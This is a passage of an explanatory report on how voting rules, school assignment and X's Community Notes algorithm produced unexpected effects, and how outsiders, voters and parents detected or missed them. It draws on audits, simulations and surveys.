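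Both reversals happen only when the vote counts fall within a limited range. If fewer than about 5,200 of Palin's voters had switched to Peltola, Palin would have stayed ahead of Begich and Peltola would still have won. If more than about 8,400 had switched, Peltola would have had enough votes to beat Begich in the final round.

The ballots also show that voters preferred Begich to Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451, and to Palin by 101,217 to 63,618. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) confirms from the cast vote records that he would have beaten either rival head to head. The round-by-round totals could not have shown this, because officials count a ballot's next choice only after its first choice is eliminated, and Palin and Peltola both reached the final round.

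Such cases seem to be rare. Graham-Squire and McCune knew of only two earlier monotonicity failures among hundreds of American ranked-choice elections, and of no earlier case in which voters would have got a better result by not voting. There may have been others, since some places do not publish their ballots.

It is also debatable whether the wrong person won. Peltola had the most first choices, and Graham-Squire and McCune do not think the election necessarily counts against ranked-choice voting. Clelland (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, estimated the results under two other systems. Peltola would probably still have won if voters had ticked every candidate they approved of. Begich would almost certainly have won if they had scored each candidate and the top two had gone to a runoff. *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff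 Voting* (2023), which defends ranked-choice voting, calls this pattern of ballots exceptionally rare.

### How Boston parents learned to game school admissions

In Alaska, nobody seems to have voted with these reversals in mind. In Boston, many families made tactical use of the rule that assigned children to state schools. They ranked up to five schools, and the school district then did the following:

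1. It looked only at first choices. Each school admitted the children who had ranked it first until it was full, giving priority to groups such as siblings of current pupils and children living nearby, with a lottery to break ties.
2. It took the children who still had no place and looked at their second choices, but only at schools with seats left.
3. It repeated this for third, fourth and fifth choices.

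A child who missed her first choice could find her second already full, even if she lived next door to it and the children who had taken the places lived miles away. She would have got in if she had ranked it first. Families therefore had a reason to leave a favourite school off their list if they had little chance of a place there.

Some parents understood this. In October 2003 the West Zone Parents Group was advising its members to choose a less popular school first, or to follow a popular first choice with a "safe" second. The district's own guide similarly told parents to "consider choosing less popular schools" if they wanted a better chance of their first choice.

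Economists had published an analysis of the rule that year. A *Boston Globe* reporter contacted them and wrote about it, and the district invited them to a meeting. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, recall that district officials doubted at first that parents ranked schools tactically. The economists asked which elementary school was the most popular, and the officials named the Lyndon. When the economists asked whether every family nearby ranked it first, the officials said of course not, because you couldn't get in without priority.

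The district gave the economists its records and asked them to demonstrate the harm, but they could not tell from a family's list what the family really wanted. So they looked for a choice that was a mistake whatever the family wanted, such as ranking a school second when more children had ranked it first than it had places. That school would be full before the district considered anyone's second choice.

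The Lyndon had 50 places and 151 families ranked it first, so the 45 families who ranked it second wasted that choice. Of 15,135 students, 2,910 listed schools oversubscribed in this way as both their first and second choices. Of these, 782 got no place at any school on their list, and 63 of them would have got one if they had removed their second choice.

Sixty-three is a small number, but it is a minimum, because it leaves out children who got a place at a school they liked less than one they could have had, and those who would have needed to change their list in some other way. The usual statistics did not reveal a problem. Between 77% and 86% of students, depending on their year group, got their stated first choice, but some of them had ranked that school first only because they thought they could get in.

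The economists also tried to recompute the original assignments but could not reproduce 6% to 8% of them, even with the district's help. The published rule did not fully determine the assignments, because staff had placed some children by hand, definitions of a sibling varied, and some policies were not written down.

In July 2005 the Boston School Committee replaced its school assignment rule with deferred acceptance, under which schools at first offer places only provisionally. A child rejected by her first choice applies to her second. If she has higher priority than a child with a provisional place there, she takes that place and the other child applies to the next school on his list. This rule is strategy-proof, meaning no family can do better by misstating its preferences. Thomas Payzant, the superintendent, argued that such a rule "levels the playing field" for parents who do not strategise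 or who strategise badly.

### How long it took, and who noticed

| Effect | Rule adopted | Effect found | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama paradox | 1852 | After the 1880 census, about 30 years later | The Census Office's chief clerk |
| Negative vote weight | 1957 | By 1994, up to 37 years later | Specialists in electoral law |
| Monotonicity failure in Alaska | 2020 | 2022, within weeks of the first election | Mathematicians |
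| Tactical school choice in Boston | 1999 | By 2003, within about four years | Economists and organised parents |

Theorists knew that ranked-choice voting could violate monotonicity long before Alaskans adopted it, so mathematicians knew what to look for once the ballots were available. Alvin Roth, one of the economists who advised Boston, had written in 1991 about the failure of similar rules for assigning young British doctors to jobs, but Boston used such a rule for years afterwards.

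Job titles are a poor guide to who will notice an effect. Seaton was a clerk and fixing laws was not Zicht's job, but both knew their subject extremely well. Boston's parents are the closest example here of ordinary users finding an effect themselves, and they had a strong incentive because their children's schooling depended on it. They mostly used what they knew to fill in their forms to their own advantage, much as CDU supporters did in Dresden. People who discover an emergent effect have less motive to get it fixed because they can often benefit from it, at least until everyone else learns about it.

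### Can mathematicians find the problems first?

One response to these cases is to look for a voting rule's flaws mathematically, before another election like Dresden's reveals them. Mathematicians can define a desirable property, called an axiom, and prove whether a rule has it for every possible set of votes.

Readers can sometimes prove what a rule will do before anyone uses it. The proof that deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for students dates from the 1980s, so Boston did not have to test the method on students to find out. There is also a simple proof that some methods of allocating seats can never produce the Alabama paradox, in which a state loses a seat because the total number of seats grows. The Sainte-Laguë method, which Germany adopted in 2008, is equivalent to handing out seats one at a time, so adding a 300th seat leaves the first 299 where they were.

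Other proofs show that no rule can have every desirable property. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that the group's preference between two options should not depend on what people think of a third. Alaska's election violated it, since Begich would have beaten Peltola if Palin had not run. Michel Balinski and Peyton Young proved that no method of allocating seats can always give each state its exact share, rounded up or down, and also guarantee that a growing state never loses a seat to a shrinking one. Electowiki's *Alabama paradox* page uses their theorem to explain Seaton's discovery.

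These theorems help anyone choosing a rule, because they show that the choice is partly about which faults to accept. But they do not show whether a possible fault will ever matter, because that depends on the voters. Graham-Squire and McCune attribute Alaska's reversals to a close contest and to a candidate, Palin, who had devoted supporters but whom most voters did not want. In Germany, negative vote weight depended on overhang seats, and Lübbert notes that almost every election since reunification has produced about a dozen of them. A reader in 1957 could have worked out that the effect was possible, but not how often it would happen after the country's borders and parties had changed.

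Proofs also cover only the questions people have asked, and they hold only under stated assumptions. A mathematician in 1852 could have proved that Hamilton's method sometimes takes a seat from a state when the House grows, but only if he had already suspected it. The guarantee for deferred acceptance assumes that families can list as many schools as they like. If a city adopts the method but limits the list to five, some families will again have to think strategically about which schools to list.

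A voting rule can seem to guarantee a result that it has only happened to produce in past elections. The mathematician Friedrich Pukelsheim proposed a method for Germany that he described as free of overhang seats, and it would have produced none in 2005. But in 2009 the CSU, the CDU's Bavarian sister party, won all 45 constituencies in Bavaria with enough second votes for only 42 seats. The method would have left it with three overhang seats, and Pappi and Herrmann concluded that Pukelsheim's claim was empirical and did not follow from the method's logic.

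People sometimes adopt a rule despite a known problem. Germany's parliament began using Hamilton's method in 1987, more than a century after Seaton's calculation.

Seaton ran the rule on realistic inputs, changed one thing at a time and looked for anything odd. This kind of test can reveal problems without a theorem and before anyone is harmed. Mehr Demokratie did much the same with the 2011 German law. Before Boston changed its rule, the economists ran deferred acceptance on the lists that families had submitted for 2001–02. It gave 73.7% of elementary pupils their stated first choice, compared with 77.9% under the old rule, so the economists expected little disruption even if families were slow to change how they filled in their lists. Such a trial is easy to run, but it uses choices that people made under the old rule. Families may submit quite different lists once they understand that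 they can safely list the schools they really want.

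## What have outsiders found in Community Notes, where rule and data are both public?

Community Notes is X's system of volunteer corrections. X publishes the ratings daily, along with the code that uses them to choose which notes to show. Anyone can download both, whereas the economists who studied Boston's school assignments had to get the records from the district. Outsiders have used the ratings and code to investigate an accusation of tampering and to find several serious weaknesses, though they usually found these years after X introduced the rule that caused them.

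### How the formula picks notes

X, then called Twitter, began testing Community Notes in the United States in January 2021. Contributors rate a note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, and the software converts these ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0. If X showed the notes with the highest average rating, whichever political side had more raters could get its notes shown and keep the other side's hidden. X therefore uses a bridging algorithm, which favours notes approved by people who usually disagree, rather than notes with the most approval overall.

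The software treats each rating as the sum of four parts:

rating = overall mean + rater leniency + note helpfulness + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

Leniency is a rater's general tendency to call notes helpful. Viewpoints are positions on a scale with zero in the middle. If a rater and a note are on the same side of zero, the product of their viewpoints is positive and raises the predicted rating. If they are on opposite sides, the product is negative and lowers it. Without any information about raters' politics, the software searches for the set of numbers that best reproduces all the ratings at once, and people who consistently rate notes alike end up on the same side of the scale.

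X shows a note if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40, according to *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The live system has other conditions, but this is the main one.

Suppose the overall mean is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and each has a viewpoint of either +1 or −1. Three notes each receive 100 ratings:

| Note | Raters at +1 | Raters at −1 | Rated Helpful | Helpfulness | Note viewpoint | Shown? |
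|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, all Helpful | 10, all Not Helpful | 90% | 0.30 | +0.50 | No |
| B | 50, of whom 35 Helpful | 50, of whom 35 Helpful | 70% | 0.50 | 0 | Yes |
| C | 100, all Helpful | None | 100% | 0.13 | +0.67 | No |

For note A, the software has to find numbers that predict 1 for one side and 0 for the other. A helpfulness of 0.3 and a viewpoint of 0.5 do this, because 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. These numbers stay the same however large the approving side is. Note B has less support overall, but both sides gave it an average of 0.7, so viewpoint explains none of the approval and the software attributes it to helpfulness.

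For note C, helpfulness and viewpoint must add up to 0.8, but the ratings don't determine how to split that total. The software sets the split by penalizing large values. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that penalizes helpfulness five times as heavily as viewpoint. The software therefore attributes most of the approval to shared politics, and note C gets the lowest helpfulness of the three notes despite its unanimous support.

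### What X publishes, and what Meta and TikTok don't

X says it has released the code and data so that anyone can "audit, analyze" the system. According to X's *Open-source code* page, running the code on the data reproduces the live system's scores and decisions from the time X collected the data. By March 2025 the files contained about 135 million ratings of 1.9 million notes, from 1.15 million contributors. Each rating includes a timestamp and a code number for the rater.

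The files list posts only by identification number, so researchers have to retrieve the text from X, where many posts are no longer available. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tried to collect posts for *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (2026), 33% of those with a publicly visible note had disappeared, compared with 15% of those whose proposed notes had stayed hidden. X also publishes nothing about the contributors' politics or demographics.

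Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, introduced its own version in 2025, using X's open-source algorithm as the basis for its rating system. Meta's *Community Notes* page explains the rule in words. Contributors who have disagreed in the past must agree that a note is helpful, and a contributor's ratings start to count only after the tenth. People can also browse the published notes. But in September 2026 Meta was still "working on how we can best share this information" about the system's performance. TikTok has a similar feature called Footnotes. Truong and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither company gave outsiders access to its data or algorithm, so they used X's code for their own study.

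A Facebook user who suspects that Meta has hidden a note therefore cannot check by rerunning the calculation. However, people whose posts receive a note can ask Meta for another review, in which different contributors rate the note. Meta removes the note if those contributors agree that it is unhelpful.

### Did somebody at X remove a note by hand?

In 2023 some people suspected X of removing a note by hand from a Chinese official's post. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, investigated this for his essay *What do I think about Community Notes?* using the published files, without needing X's cooperation. He concluded that the scoring software had removed the note automatically.

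Explaining why the software had done it was much harder. The formula estimates every rater's viewpoint and every note's helpfulness together, so ratings on unrelated notes can change how much a rating on this one counts. "Too many people voted against it" would therefore be a poor explanation. Buterin pointed out that the calculation can have more than one solution, and that a tiny change in the ratings might tip it from one to another. X also ran the formula several times under different conditions before deciding on a note, and the code came to 6,282 lines in 22 files. Somebody who already distrusted X would have found "an employee deleted it" much easier to follow than the true explanation, and probably easier to believe.

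Bouchaud and Ramaciotti later ran the basic formula on nearly all the ratings up to March 2025. When a random note that X had shown was compared with a random note it had not, the shown note had the higher helpfulness score 92% of the time. Their version left out the live system's extra layers, so they would not have expected a perfect match.

These checks depend on the files being complete. If X left out some ratings, the published data could still produce the announced result, as the ballots did after the paving contractor's fraud. Contributors who remembered when they rated a note could look for a rating made at that time, but they could hardly check anyone else's ratings.

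### Why so few election notes appear

X first tested the formula in the United States, where a single left-right scale describes politics fairly well, so the formula might have worked badly elsewhere. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined this in 13 countries, including Japan, Brazil, Israel and Poland. They estimated the politics of X accounts from which members of parliament the accounts followed, and compared these estimates with the viewpoints that the formula had inferred from ratings alone.

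The formula found the main political divide in every country. An account's political position predicted which side of zero the notes on its posts would fall on, with an average accuracy score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Japan and Brazil, the divide reflected attitudes to elites and institutions as well as left against right. This is good news for X, which could have claimed it without releasing the ratings, but outsiders could not have confirmed it without them.

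The same study found a cost. X had shown only 12% of the notes that called a post misleading. Contributors had agreed that another 3% were unhelpful, and the remaining 85% stayed hidden because too few people with different viewpoints had agreed either way. Notes about elections did worse than others from the same weeks:

| Election | Election notes shown | All notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
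| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By comparison, X showed 39% of notes about scams and impersonation, which people on both sides dislike. Among the American accounts that attracted many notes, X showed notes on about 3% of Elon Musk's posts for which users had proposed them, and on fewer than 0.1% of such posts from Kamala Harris's campaign.

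A low rate does not prove that readers missed good corrections, since Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not check whether each hidden note was accurate, and election notes may be worse on average because more people write them to score political points. But some hidden notes were accurate. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, a post with 4.6 million views falsely claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update. DiResta recounts in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that people and AI systems wrote more than 50 notes correcting it. None of them appeared, and this was not for lack of ratings.

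A careful reader of the rule could have predicted this emergent effect, because a note that needs support from both sides will often fail on subjects that divide them, however accurate it is. But the reader could not have worked out how large the effect would be, or that it would be so much larger in the American election than in the German one. X expanded the system worldwide in 2023, and the first version of the study came out in 2025.

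### Did raters learn to agree with the majority?

Some effects depend on how contributors respond to the rule, as with the Boston parents. In September 2022 Twitter introduced a score called Rating Impact, which rises when a contributor's rating matches the final decision on a note and falls when it doesn't. New contributors have to reach a minimum score before they can write notes. Twitter wanted to reward people with a good record, but somebody who wants to write notes can also raise the score by guessing what the majority will say.

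Alimohammadi and colleagues looked for signs of this in the public ratings from June 2022 to May 2023. They ran X's code week by week to recover each rater's estimated viewpoint, and compared the periods before and after 1 October. They found several changes:

- The share of raters on the smaller side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%.
- Among 1,202 people active in both periods, shared viewpoint became a weaker guide to how they rated a note. The correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.53.
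- Raters on the smaller side gave less of their attention to controversial notes. The share of their ratings that went to such notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to everyone else's.
- On uncontroversial topics, the share of annotated posts whose first note eventually succeeded rose from 6.2% to 19.9%. On controversial ones it rose only from 6.1% to 12.6%.

This evidence fits the idea that people in the minority began to vote with the majority or avoid arguments they would lose, but it doesn't prove it. Twitter also relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time, which is partly why success rates rose on both kinds of topic. In October, it made notes visible to everyone in the United States, and Musk bought the company, later laying off much of its trust and safety staff (Columbia Journalism Review, *Get Noted*, 2025). Any of these changes could have affected who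 took part and how they rated. To separate established users' behaviour from the effect of new arrivals, the researchers compared the two groups and found that established users' viewpoints had shifted further. This makes new arrivals a less likely explanation for the shift, but the other changes could have influenced established users too.

The weaker correlation may also mean that people have started rating notes more on their merits and less on their politics, which is what X wanted. But the researchers also found that the formula's errors in predicting the following week's ratings rose by 76% after the change. This counts somewhat against that explanation, because such a rise would be odd if raters were converging on the quality of the notes, though a sudden influx of inexperienced raters might have the same effect.

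They suggest judging raters by how consistent they are, given their viewpoint, so that someone who steadily disagrees with the majority keeps their influence. On ratings from 2023 and 2024, this reduced the median prediction error by 28% and the average error by 6%. Predicting ratings better may not mean choosing better notes, and nobody knows how raters would behave if X adopted the method.

The ratings needed for this study were public by June 2023, but the version of the study with these results is from May 2026, more than three and a half years after the rule changed. Although the files were easy to download, someone still had to suspect the effect, reconstruct the viewpoints for every week, and separate one cause from several others.

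### How many people does it take to hide a note?

Truong and colleagues used simulated data to study deliberate manipulation, because real ratings don't show which notes deserved to succeed or which raters were honest. They created 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, gave each note a true helpfulness, and generated about 1.8 million ratings in a realistic pattern. They then ran X's code on those ratings to see whether it could recover each note's true helpfulness.

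In an easy test, with no political polarisation and everyone rating every note, the code hid only 1.3% of the notes it should have shown. With realistic numbers of ratings, it hid roughly 40% or more, even though all the raters were honest. When raters varied widely in how lenient they were, it hid over 80%.

The researchers then added raters who marked down notes they knew to be helpful. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the code hid every note that deserved to appear. X has a filter that discards a rater's ratings if fewer than two-thirds of them match the final decisions. The filter worked well when there were few dishonest raters, but when there were more, they influenced the final decisions so much that their ratings looked normal.

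A coordinated group that attacked only one side's notes had to make up about 20% of raters to hide all of them, and the other side's notes were unaffected. When raters were more polarised, or chose which notes to rate according to their politics, as few as 5% could hide 90% of the targeted notes.

These percentages come from a simulation and may not apply to X, which has added defences against coordination. On X, five per cent of raters would be more than 57,000 people. But the simulation spread dishonest raters across the notes at random, whereas a real group would concentrate on the notes it cared about. The median note has only 26 ratings, so five people could supply almost a fifth of them.

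Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* found five accounts working together during Britain's 2024 election. They repeatedly argued, sometimes in identical words, that posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other Conservatives needed no note. They also marked down 97% of the corrective notes on those posts. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, counted 84 posts on which the campaign seems to have removed more notes than usual. Some notes survived, and some of the group's objections were fair. Notes on a prime minister's posts probably attract far more than 26 ratings, so it is hard to say how much difference five accounts made. Nobody knows who ran them, and X did not answer Indicator's questions.

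This seems to be the first documented case of political manipulation of Community Notes, and outsiders found the corrupted input in the published data. Indicator could look for accounts that behaved alike because X publishes each rater's code number, but the analysis came more than a year after the election. Most election offices could never publish similar data, because linking a person's votes across many elections would soon reveal who they were.

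A small number of people also write a large share of the notes. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) finds contributions highly concentrated in the public data from 2021 to 2025, and in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, 1% of those allowed to write notes had written 31% of them. But X opened note-writing to automated accounts in July 2025, and Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Findings from the older data may therefore be out of date, particularly those about who writes notes and how quickly.

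### Has X changed the algorithm because of outsiders?

X changes the algorithm often, but tracing any change to an outside finding is difficult. Its release notes for March 2025 describe two updates made in the same week. One gave some notes more time to gather ratings on particular topics. The other improved a model that delays a note if it looks likely to lose its helpful status. X explained the changes but credited nobody outside the company.

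The strongest case for outside influence concerns how quickly notes appear. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research in which a note attached within 12 hours roughly halved a post's reposts, while one attached after about 48 hours reduced them by less than 10%. In early 2025, half of the notes that succeeded did so more than 15 hours after the original post. In November 2025, X began testing a new scoring method that might show many more notes. Researchers who had criticised the delays told the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, that public criticism had led to this test. X's announcements don't confirm this, though in describing another experiment X wrote that people "want notes fast".

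X has added at least two defences against manipulation. One looks for suspicious similarities between raters and "automatically prevents those ratings from contributing to notes achieving helpful status", according to X, as quoted by Social Media Today. The other asks randomly chosen raters for their opinion of notes that are about to appear. As X describes them, both stop a group from getting a bad note shown. The accounts in Britain and the dishonest raters in the simulation were trying to hide notes. The defences may help there too, but X doesn't say so.

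Outsiders can also propose changes. In a 2024 version of the guidance in its code repository, X invited alternative scoring ideas "outside the core algorithm" and said it was looking for ways to let people contribute to the core. X develops the code internally and publishes it when it deploys an update, so outsiders see a new rule only once it is in use. Researchers have kept proposing changes to the core. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) object that the formula gives every rater equal influence after adjusting for ideology, and offer a version meant to need fewer ratings and better resist manipulation.

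X has a reasonable case for keeping the bridging rule. In *The Making of Community Notes*, Asterisk's interview with the team that built the system, a member called Jay says that with open code and open data "you can't just naively add up" votes, because manipulators can study the system too. The team also wanted notes that people across the political spectrum would find helpful, and there is some evidence that they succeeded. Earlier studies summarised by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the notes X shows tend to agree with professional fact-checkers and that users trust them more than warnings from experts. If X lowered the threshold to show more election notes, it would also show more partisan ones, and the trust might not last. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti accept that the system has benefits, and they want platforms to use it alongside professional fact-checkers, as X originally intended.

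More data will not resolve that disagreement, because it is about what the rule should achieve, but everyone involved can at least base their arguments on the same data.

### Why the "For You" feed is different

X has also published code for "For You", its feed of recommended posts, and called this transparency too, but outsiders have been able to do far less with that code than with Community Notes.

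Twitter first released the code for its feed in March 2023. The feed ranked posts by predicting how likely a user was to like, repost or reply to each one, then adding up the predictions with different weights. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, found that these weights were the most revealing item and were missing from the code. Twitter kept them in another file because it adjusted them often, and had to publish them separately. It changed them at least once soon after the release.

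Twitter did not publish the models that made the predictions or the data used to train them. Without these, nobody could calculate why a particular post had reached a particular user. For most types of rule-breaking content, Twitter also left out the code for the detection models, which can quietly reduce a post's reach. Narayanan accepted that publishing the prediction models or their training data would violate users' privacy, and called this an inherent limit of publishing any social network's code. The code did show that paying subscribers' posts had their scores multiplied by two to four, but only Twitter could measure how many extra readers this brought them.

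In January 2026 X released code for a new version of its feed algorithm. Musk had promised to publish it and to release updates every four weeks with notes on what had changed, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The new feed uses a model related to Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to predict how users will react. X also withheld the weights given to different reactions "for security reasons", although in 2023 outsiders could see, for example, that a reply that drew an answer from the original author counted as much as 75 reposts.

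In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun of Cornell University called the code "redacted" and said it gave a false impression that somebody could use it for an audit. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks at the University of Graz, had the code to run the algorithm but lacked the trained model it needs. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted the training data, because a model trained on biased data can produce biased results even if the code is neutral. *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), a comment from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, explains how that might happen. Populist and right-wing posts attract a disproportionate number of angry reactions, so a model trained to predict reactions will favour them even if nobody writes a political preference into the code.

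Musk answered that the algorithm was "dumb" but that people could at least watch X improve it, and that no other social media company did the same. The comparison is fair up to a point, since X is the only major social network to have released even parts of its recommendation code. In July 2026 he went further, saying X would publish its entire codebase "with no exceptions" after a security review and let third parties verify that it matched the software on X's servers (The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026)). Hutchinson (2026) pointed out that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short (*Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*). Ten days after the announcement, X had still not named any auditors or explained how an audit would work, according to IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026).

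Pensler's *Auf GitHub* reports that in August X published more of the feed's code, this time including the system that filters problematic content. That addresses one of the gaps Narayanan found in 2023. Another is that outsiders have to take X's word that it runs the published code, which an independent check against X's servers would address. With Community Notes, outsiders can test this themselves by rerunning the code and comparing the results with the notes on the site. To do the same for the feed, they would also need the trained model and data about the user whose feed they wanted to reproduce, and an audit of the code would not give them either.

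## Do the people affected read, understand and check?

Most of the people who have tested Community Notes are researchers, journalists or programmers. Organisations that publish a procedure often intend it for a wider public, such as the voters, users or parents affected by the result. To catch a bad outcome themselves, these people would have to read what is published, understand it, and check it against what happened. Researchers have measured how often people do each of these, but in such different settings that multiplying the rates would be meaningless.

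### How many people open the fine print?

Some of the clearest figures on reading come from software licences, the long contracts that buyers accept by clicking a button. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence, and most of them read only a small part.

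Finding the licence took these shoppers almost no effort, so Bakos and colleagues concluded that the obstacle was the effort of reading and understanding it. If they are right, an organiser won't gain many readers by putting the link in a better place. A reward may not help either if it is mentioned only in the text. The software company PC Pitstop once added a clause to its licence offering money to people who read it and got in touch. According to *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, four months passed before somebody claimed $1,000.

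The licence figures are probably near the low end. Someone buying a photo editor doesn't expect a dispute over the contract and has much less at stake than the Boston parents did. But a motivated reader may also have to understand something much harder than a licence, such as the 6,282 lines of code behind Community Notes.

### Do German voters know which vote counts?

People can learn a rule without reading it, from school, the news or long habit. Since 1953, Germans have had two votes in federal elections, and the second, for a party, determines how many seats each party gets. *Teutonic Shift*, a post on the blog electoral-vote.com, points out that this is printed on the ballot paper above the column for the second vote.

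Behnke's *Der Einfluss der Kenntnis des Wahlsystems auf das Wahlverhalten* (2015) reports a survey that asked 3,911 people around the 2013 election which vote was decisive for the distribution of seats. Of these, 57% correctly named the second vote, 18% chose the first vote, 15% thought both mattered equally, and the rest gave no answer.

Some of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses. Behnke assumed that people who didn't know picked one of the three answers at random. If a share x of those answering really knew, the share who got it right would be:

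x + (1 − x)/3

Among people who gave an answer, 63.2% were right, which implies that about 45% knew the rule and the rest guessed. The share who knew would be somewhat higher if guessers tended to choose the first vote because its name makes it sound more important. Allowing for the people who gave no answer, Behnke estimated that 40% to 45% of everyone in the survey knew the rule. He suspected that the people surveyed were better educated than voters in general, so the share among all voters may be lower.

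Earlier surveys also suggest that many respondents guessed. In 1990, about half of West Germans and 30% of East Germans answered correctly. When interviewers asked the same people again, only 58% of the West Germans who had first answered correctly did so again.

This ignorance may affect how people vote. Behnke compared respondents' votes with the party they seemed to like best. Among those who knew which vote was decisive, just under 13% gave their second vote to a different party, compared with 16% of those who thought both votes mattered equally. The groups did not differ significantly in how they used their first vote, which makes it more likely that misunderstanding the second vote explains the gap. The gap is small, but it suggests that some people unknowingly give their more important vote to a party they like less.

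Somebody who doesn't know that the second vote determines the seats is unlikely to notice negative vote weight, where an extra second vote could make a party lose a seat. An early draft of Germany's 2023 electoral reform would have renamed the two votes "constituency vote" and "main vote", but the final law kept the old names. In *Dauerbaustelle Wahlrecht?*, Faas and Michl (2026) write that German reformers have repeatedly stressed the need for an understandable system and then set it aside. Faas and Michl expect voters to be able to follow how their votes shape parliament, but not to know how to calculate the seats. Under the rules used since 2025, a candidate can win a constituency and still not enter parliament if their party has too few second votes in that state, which may baffle voters who overrate the first vote.

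### Understanding a rule and missing its mistakes

A clearer explanation would presumably help people predict what a rule will do, but it may not help them recognise a bad result. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model.

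The model calculated a price by adding up amounts for features such as floor area and the number of bathrooms. Some participants saw this formula, while others saw only the predicted price. The formula used two features for some participants and eight for others. The researchers kept the predictions nearly the same, so that any difference in people's answers would come from how the model was shown to them.

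In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at working out what the model would predict, as advocates of transparency would hope. The experiment also included two unusual one-bedroom apartments, one with two bathrooms and one with three. The model's predictions for these were much too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of how few bedrooms there were.

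For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the formula stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who couldn't. For the one with two bathrooms, people who could see the formula estimated the actual price less accurately than those who couldn't, and people who had no model did better than either group. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave similar results. In both experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula also made the largest errors on ordinary apartments.

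The researchers suspected that people were so focused on the formula that they overlooked how unusual the apartments were. The later experiments support this. In one, people estimated all the prices themselves before seeing the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those who saw the formula in the earlier experiments. In another, the researchers told some people in a note that the apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

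The participants were laypeople doing a short online task with a pricing model, not a voting rule, but something similar could easily happen with a published count. A parent who knows that the site with the most votes wins can confirm that the car park won, and may stop there without noticing that most parents wanted somewhere green. The note about unusual apartments suggests that pointing out the cases that deserve a second look would be an easy remedy. For example, an election office could flag any round of a ranked-choice count with a gap of fewer than 50 votes, as in Oakland.

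### Who checks a printed ballot?

Some American voters use a ballot-marking device, a touchscreen machine that prints their choices on a paper ballot, which they then take to a scanner to be counted. If malicious software prints the wrong candidate, a risk-limiting audit will confirm the wrong result, because it checks the count against those same paper ballots. Only the voter knows which candidate they chose, so catching the error depends on voters reading their ballots.

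In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues tested whether voters notice when a machine prints their ballot incorrectly. In 2019 they set up mock polling places in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and recruited 241 people to try what they described as a new type of voting machine. The ballot had 13 races from the city's 2018 election. The researchers had modified real voting machines so that every printed ballot differed from the voter's choices in one race.

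Of the 91 people who received no special encouragement to check, 40% looked at the printout for at least two seconds, and 6.6% told a poll worker about the error. The researchers tried various ways of improving this with other participants:

| Encouragement | People | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 40% | 6.6% |
| Sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 7% |
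| Spoken reminder on arrival | 30 | 47% | 7% |
| After printing: "the paper ballot is the official record" | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| After printing: "Have you carefully reviewed each selection?" | 31 | 39% | 13% |
| Official-record reminder, plus a list of candidates to vote for | 13 | 100% | 38% |
| Question about reviewing, plus a list of candidates to vote for | 21 | 95% | 86% |

The sign had no effect, and 11 of the 30 people in that group didn't notice it. Reminders worked better when given after the ballot had printed, though not on everyone. When a poll worker asked one participant about reviewing the paper, the participant replied, "I checked it on the screen, it better be right."

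The lists made by far the biggest difference, but the groups given them were small. The researchers had also chosen the candidates at random, so people may have checked more carefully than usual because they had been told to vote for unfamiliar names. Voters who bring a list of their own choices might not do as well.

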